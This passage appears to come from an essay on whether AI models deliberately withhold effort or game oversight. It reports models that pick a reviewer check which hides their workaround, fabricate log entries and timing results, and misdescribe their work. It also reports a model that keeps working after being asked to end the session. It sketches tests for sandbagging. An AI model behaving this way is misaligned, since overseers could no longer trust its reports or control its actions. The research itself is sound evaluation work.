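The strongest evidence that a model acted deliberately came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. After it had used a workaround on the type errors, the researchers let it choose how a reviewer would check its work. It almost always picked the narrow check that would miss the workaround, but it always picked the fuller check after a run in which it had done the job properly. In the guessing game, it cheated in 41 of 98 runs although the rules forbade this. When the prompt added that a grader would read the log of its guesses, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs and made up log entries in 26 of those 45, which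 neither a habit of brevity nor a misreading would lead a model to do.

### Models that do more than the task needs

The August researchers also found evidence against a general reluctance to work, which could otherwise explain many gaps. They asked models what value a setting would have when a program ran. The first file showed a plausible value, but finding the real one meant following the setting through a chain of files, each pointing to the next. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash kept following the chain as the researchers lengthened it to 100 files.

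Gemini explored far more than one task required. When the researchers asked what a small software environment was for, Gemini took an average of 13.6 steps to answer, and up to 80, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9. Both models often kept trying to speed up the chart program after being told that the project was cancelled and needed no further work. Gemini continued even when asked to end the session. These models were therefore not consistently limiting their effort.

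The chain of files would also make a good test of withheld effort. Each step is easy, and the number of files the model opens shows where it stopped. If the model has a fixed habit of stopping early, it should stop at about the same depth however long the chain is. If it weighs the likely benefit against the work required, it should give up sooner when it can see that the chain is long. If it stops because it believes the answer can't be found, telling it that the chain ends after 40 files should keep it going.

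### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's reasoning may not state why it stopped. The August researchers studied several settings in which an honest report would have disclosed a problem, such as tests that the model couldn't run, and they tested 20 models in some of these settings. They found many misleading reports, but the reasoning before them often contained no plan to mislead. A typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done."

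In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro reported a timing result it had never obtained, and it did so again in 38 of 100 continuations. When an automated reviewer asked whether anyone had verified the speed, the model made up figures in 109 of 691 replies. The researchers think 38% is too high for an ordinary hallucination, but they also suggest that training may have rewarded reports that sound successful. That suggestion seems to weaken their first point, since a trained habit can often produce false statements without any intention to deceive.

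An explicit statement of motive can be just as hard to interpret. On the programming task with the faulty test, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes reached the honest solution in its reasoning and then wrote something like "But wait, I want to pass". The researchers reran the reasoning from that point while rejecting sentences of this kind. The model took the shortcut only 5.1 percentage points more often with the sentence than without it (95% interval −1 to 11). The statement may be a by-product of whatever pushed the model towards the shortcut, rather than the cause of the shortcut.

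Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle whether it chose to hold back. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on security tasks and found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked about it. AISI says the word "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

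A model's own account can also mislead the person checking it. peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged some runs as cheating, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded innocent. The numbers in those descriptions turned out to differ from the ones in its code.

A model's reasoning is more useful as evidence when it contradicts the model's answer. When the August researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B whether its work on the type errors was complete and correct, its reasoning described the work as incomplete or incorrect in 92% of cases, but only 33% of its replies did.

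### Models' reports of their own motivation

Nahum and colleagues, who found that discouraging statements made models do less, also asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do each task, from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of .88 when the researchers asked twice. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, got low ones.

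The ratings also predicted behaviour. When a model had to choose one of two tasks to carry out, it was more likely to choose the one it had separately rated higher. Ratings correlated .31 to .44 with a language model's judgement of the effort in the answer, .33 to .41 with its judgement of overall performance, and .18 to .30 with the answer's length. Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, but don't claim that they experience any.

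These correlations don't show that low motivation caused low effort, because they compare different tasks. No model could count to a billion in one answer, for example, so it would get a low mark for completion however motivated it was. The motivation ratings also seem to reflect ability. Nahum and colleagues had the models rate their interest, sense of challenge, mastery, fear and the task's value, and found two factors, which they call "want" and "able". The "able" factor, made up of mastery and fear, correlated .80 with overall motivation. A low motivation rating may therefore be a prediction that the model will do badly.

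Comparing runs of the same task would remove most of this problem, because differences in difficulty could not explain why a model did less in the runs where it reported less motivation. The discouraging statements allow such a comparison, and they lowered both the motivation ratings and the effort. But one of them included the phrase "no point in trying hard", and a model that follows instructions might do less after reading that whether or not it has anything like motivation. The models in this study are also fairly old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

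### Is any of this deliberate?

A model withholds effort deliberately only if it registers that it could do more of what the user wanted, and stops because of the effect it expects stopping to have. These conditions concern how the behaviour works and leave open whether the model experiences anything.

The strongest evidence for deliberate behaviour is that some models adjust very precisely to consequences. GPT-OSS-120B chose a weak check only when it had something to hide, and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped submitting degraded charts when it learned that a check would catch them. This is hard to explain unless the models were using information about what a checker would find.

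Training may have produced the gap without anything like a decision by the model. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, argues that a model can learn to pass a check without doing the task if training rewards it for passing. In Gray Swan's benchmark, described in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the rate of such behaviour was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, and above 10% for models from several other developers. The Decoder reports that AISI also found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. A model trained this way might do only what gets checked, just as a habit of giving short answers makes it stop after five items.

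The deflationary reading is probably right about where the behaviour comes from. But people learn to deceive too, and the origin of a tendency doesn't settle how it works. Its flexibility matters more. A simple reflex might respond to the word "grader" wherever it appeared, but it would be much less likely to distinguish between two kinds of review based on which would expose a particular workaround. "Deliberate" seems a fair description of GPT-OSS-120B's shortcuts, but it would be a very poor description of GPT-4o's 326-word essay, where a habit of brevity explains everything that Ma and Liu observed.

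Evidence that models cheat deliberately doesn't show that they underperform deliberately. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B took shortcuts to pass, while a model that underperforms strategically is trying to get a low score. The cheating does show that some models can act on beliefs about oversight, which strategic underperformance would require. The Goodhart Labs result is closer to underperformance because Fable 5.2 did less work, but nothing in it suggests that the model was aiming for wrong sums.

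### Evidence beyond the gap

Before calling withheld effort deliberate, an evaluator should find out what the model believes it can do. Honesty raises the same problem, since a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. To check beliefs about effort, the evaluator could ask the model whether it can complete the task and how long that would take, in separate runs with nothing at stake. If the model answers that it can't and then stops early on the task, a mistaken belief is a simpler explanation than a choice to hold back.

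A more direct test for strategic underperformance would be to change the consequences of scoring well. Suppose a model normally gets 80% on an arithmetic test. The evaluator tells it in one prompt that the developer will remove the skill from any model that scores above 50%, and in another that the developer will remove it from any model that scores below 50%. If threats distract the model, it should do worse with both prompts, but if it is protecting its skill, it should do worse only with the first. Scores of 45% and 81% would therefore be much stronger evidence of strategic underperformance than the 45% alone. The evaluator would still have to rule out that the model took the first prompt as a request to score low.

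The pattern of errors can also help show whether a model held back. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing should get about 25% right. The chance of guessing 10 or fewer correctly out of 100 is about 1 in 7,000, so a score that low is very unlikely to come from inability alone. It suggests that the model is using some information about the right answers to avoid them, though a formatting fault that shifts every answer by one letter could have the same effect. A model that is holding back could also avoid detection by aiming for 25%.

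Evidence from inside the model would be better still. Anthropic's investigators use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for signs that it regards a situation as a test. A judge then scores how strongly the readouts connect this to what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readouts tied test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect on behaviour. For withheld effort, the missing experiment would be to suppress the internal signal of test awareness and see whether the model works longer. Fast recovery after fine-tuning would add less, because it shows that the model had a skill but not why it didn't use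 it.

All of the prompt-based tests become less reliable as models get better at recognising them. A model that suspects a test may not believe a message about who will check its work. The August researchers suggest using training instead to change what models believe about this. One copy of a model would train on documents implying that people audit the work of AI agents at a certain company, and another on documents implying that nobody ever reviews it. Both copies would then get the same task and prompt, so any difference in how much work they did would come from their different beliefs.
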